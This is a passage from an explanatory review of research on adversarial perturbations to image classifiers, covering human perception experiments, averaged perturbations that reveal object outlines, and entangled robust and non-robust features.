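Veerabadran and colleagues then tested smaller perturbations without time pressure. Viewers saw two versions of one photograph side by side for as long as they liked and chose the one that looked more like a given class. Both versions showed the same object equally clearly, so only the perturbations could guide the choice. The perturbation budgets were 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels out of 255. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for how far the share of choices in the predicted direction exceeded 50%.

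| Version expected to win | Other version | Viewers | Excess over 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed towards the photograph's own class | Pushed away from that class | 389 | 3–5 points |
| Pushed towards another class | Same perturbation, mirrored left to right | 396 | 5–7 points |
| Pushed towards another class | Pushed towards a third class | 389 | 5–7 points |

In the first experiment, people might simply have preferred the sharper picture. The second compared a perturbation with a mirrored version that had matching statistics, but the unmirrored one distorted the picture more visibly. A further test suggested that people were not choosing by distortion. The third experiment addresses both problems by changing the question. People's choice between two versions of an omelette picture tended to switch when they were asked which looked more like the other target class instead of which looked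 more like a cat. A general preference for sharp or distorted pictures would not change with the question.

The effect grew with the budget but was detectable even at 2 levels out of 255. At that budget in the third experiment, people made the predicted choice in 52% of trials, and a network that the attacker had not used did so in 85.3%. If people guessed whenever the perturbation did not affect them, it decided about 4% of their choices. The same calculation gives about 71% for the network. Both detect something about the target class, but it affects the network's choices far more.

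People also made few errors when naming the object in a single perturbed image, even at 16 levels. So they could identify the true class of these images and also use a faint signal of the target class.

The signal does not seem to depend on one type of network. Perturbations biased people's choices whether they came from convolutional networks or from networks based on self-attention, the mechanism used in vision transformers. In a direct comparison, people more often chose the self-attention version as closer to the target class. Those perturbations had more structure along edges, and people's preferences correlated weakly (0.16) with the difference in edge strength. Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are sensitive to some of the same fine statistics of natural images.

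More conspicuous changes can have larger effects. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone tested people on handwritten digits with up to 14% of their pixels altered, and on photographs with a small altered patch near the border. People could often work out the network's answer. Veerabadran and colleagues point out that viewers can make an educated guess about such visible changes. They also cite a critique by Dujmović and colleagues, who found the agreement between people and networks weak and dependent on the choice of images.

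### Shapes in averaged perturbations

All these viewers saw the perturbation only as part of a photograph. Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, showed people the perturbation alone. A perturbation from one network usually looks like noise, so they averaged perturbations from many networks:

1. Choose 200 ImageNet photographs, ten from each of 20 classes.
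2. Make ten copies of each photograph with slight random noise.
3. Attack each copy separately on each of 270 networks, which gives 2,700 perturbations per photograph.
4. Average the 2,700 perturbations into one.

The averages for an untargeted, iterated version of FGSM often showed the outline of the object in the photograph. Twelve people labelled each group of 50 averages, choosing from the 20 classes. After discarding the highest and lowest scores in each group, Menn and colleagues found an average accuracy of 80.7%, compared with 5% for guessing.

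The correct answer in this test was the true class, not the class that a network gave after the attack. Menn and colleagues attribute the result to what they call masking, in which the perturbation contains a faint negative of the object's important features and so lowers their contrast when added to the photograph. *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* (Menn, Feng and Lee, 2022), an earlier version of the work, describes how the researchers inverted the perturbations and adjusted their brightness and contrast to make these features easier to see.

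The other effect is generation, in which the perturbation adds features of a different class. It was most visible in targeted attacks. The average perturbation made a Siamese cat's fur more orange and its stripes stronger when the target was "tiger", and made a hen's crest larger and redder when the target was "cock". The evidence for generation consists mainly of such examples, whereas the recognition test measured masking.

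Generation is harder to reveal by averaging. The perturbations from all the networks apply to the same car, so they tend to weaken the same wheels and outline, but there are many ways to make a car look like a snake. If each network's perturbation adds snake features in different places, averaging cancels them. Individual perturbations may therefore contain substantial target-class signal even though target-class shapes are faint in the averages.

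The distinction between masking and generation also weakens Menn and colleagues' explanation of perturbation learning. They suggest that networks can learn from relabelled images because the perturbations contain recognisable features of the target class. Masking supplies features of the original class, so it cannot teach a new network what the target class looks like. Only generation could do that, and the recognition test did not measure generation.

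### Whether averaging creates the shapes

No one would see these outlines in an ordinary perturbation, so the procedure may have created them. Brightening or inverting a perturbation cannot create outlines, because both changes are reversible, apart from any values cut off at black or white. They only make existing information easier for people to use.

If the average perturbation matches an outline, the individual perturbations must match it on average, so averaging does not create the pattern. Suppose a shared outline changes each value by 0.1 and each network adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. In one perturbation, the noise is ten times stronger than the outline. Averaging over 270 networks reduces the noise to about 0.06 and leaves the outline at 0.1, so the outline becomes visible. An ideal observer who knew the outline could already detect it in a single perturbation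 by combining evidence from thousands of values.

The random noise in step 2 is a more plausible source of false patterns, so Menn and colleagues repeated the procedure without it. The outlines were less distinct, as one would expect with a tenth as many perturbations, but they were still there.

A stronger objection is that the shared outline may contribute little to the effect of a single perturbation. VGG-16, a network not used to make the averages, identified the true class in only 5.5% of single-network perturbations, compared with 56.0% of the averages. Menn and colleagues did not show people the single-network perturbations, so the 80.7% recognition rate reflects what many perturbations have in common and does not measure how well a person could recognize the class from one.

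To test whether the common part can fool networks, Menn and colleagues kept only the sign of each value and set the size of every change to 0.02, or about 5/255. Four test networks classified 81.8% of the original photographs correctly on average. Their accuracy fell to 63.3% with perturbations from a single network and to 13.2% with the averaged perturbations. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect. The common part is therefore effective across networks, but a perturbation can fool a network without it. Nakkiran's attack fooled one network on nearly every image while leaving others almost unaffected.

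Menn and colleagues also separated the part of each averaged perturbation that covered the object from the part that covered the background. The object part alone lowered accuracy to 32–37%, while the background part, which covered a larger area, lowered it only to 61–69%. This supports the idea that the object region matters, but not necessarily that a recognisable outline does. Any effective pattern, including one that looks like noise, might work better in the regions that networks use most to classify an image.

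For their experiments on human choices, Elsayed and colleagues searched for changes that fool ten networks at once, whereas averaging takes finished perturbations and keeps what they share. Such a search may find patterns that an attack on one network would never produce. In an informal demonstration with one cat photograph, the perturbed image looked less like a dog as they reduced the number of networks. The bias in people's choices therefore shows that small perturbations can carry a target-class signal that people detect, but it doesn't show that ordinary perturbations do.

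### Small patterns inside visible ones

People may respond to these perturbations because some non-robust features are small parts of things they can see. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, call such features entangled with robust ones and distinguish them from accidental patterns in a dataset. For example, the texture of a dog's nose could predict "dog" and be easy to alter, but it belongs to the same visible object as the dog's robust outline.

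To test whether robust and non-robust features are entangled, they combined two methods from Ilyas and colleagues. They trained classifiers on perturbed images labeled with the target class, so that mainly non-robust features were useful for predicting the labels, and tested them on images rebuilt from a robust network's features. If the non-robust features were unrelated to the robust ones, the classifiers should do no better than chance on the rebuilt images. The table shows their accuracy on CIFAR-10. The column headings for rebuilt images give the L2 budget used to train the robust network.

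| Training labels | Ordinary images | Rebuilt, 1/16 | Rebuilt, 1/4 | Rebuilt, 1/2 | Rebuilt, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random targets | 46.8% | 23.3% | 22.1% | 23.4% | 21.4% |
| Fixed rule | 21.9% | 11.1% | 12.8% | 14.3% | 13.2% |

The fixed-rule row is the better test because leaked robust features can only lower its score. The classifier scored 1 to 4 percentage points above the 10% expected from guessing, which Springer and colleagues take as a lower bound on the contribution of entangled features.

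On a nine-class version of ImageNet, the fixed-rule classifier scored 22–24% on these rebuilt images, which Springer and colleagues compare with 11% for guessing. The nine classes, taken from Ilyas and colleagues, include a very large "dog" class, so a bias toward that class may have inflated the score.

The argument also requires the rebuilt images to contain no useful non-robust features. This is doubtful, because the network that Ilyas and colleagues trained on such images was still partly vulnerable to attacks. Some of the small excess over chance could therefore come from non-robust features that survived the rebuilding. Entanglement is a plausible account of some non-robust features, but this experiment gives it only modest support.

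Springer and colleagues found that targeted perturbations computed on a standard network rarely made other standard networks predict the target class. Perturbations computed on a slightly robust network, adversarially trained with a perturbation budget of about 1/16, succeeded far more often. A little adversarial training evidently leads a network to use patterns that many other networks also use.

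*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* reports that perturbations from robust networks changed what people saw, which suggests that people and networks respond to some of the same patterns. Reznik and colleagues' experiment with generated pictures suggests that the overlap is only partial.
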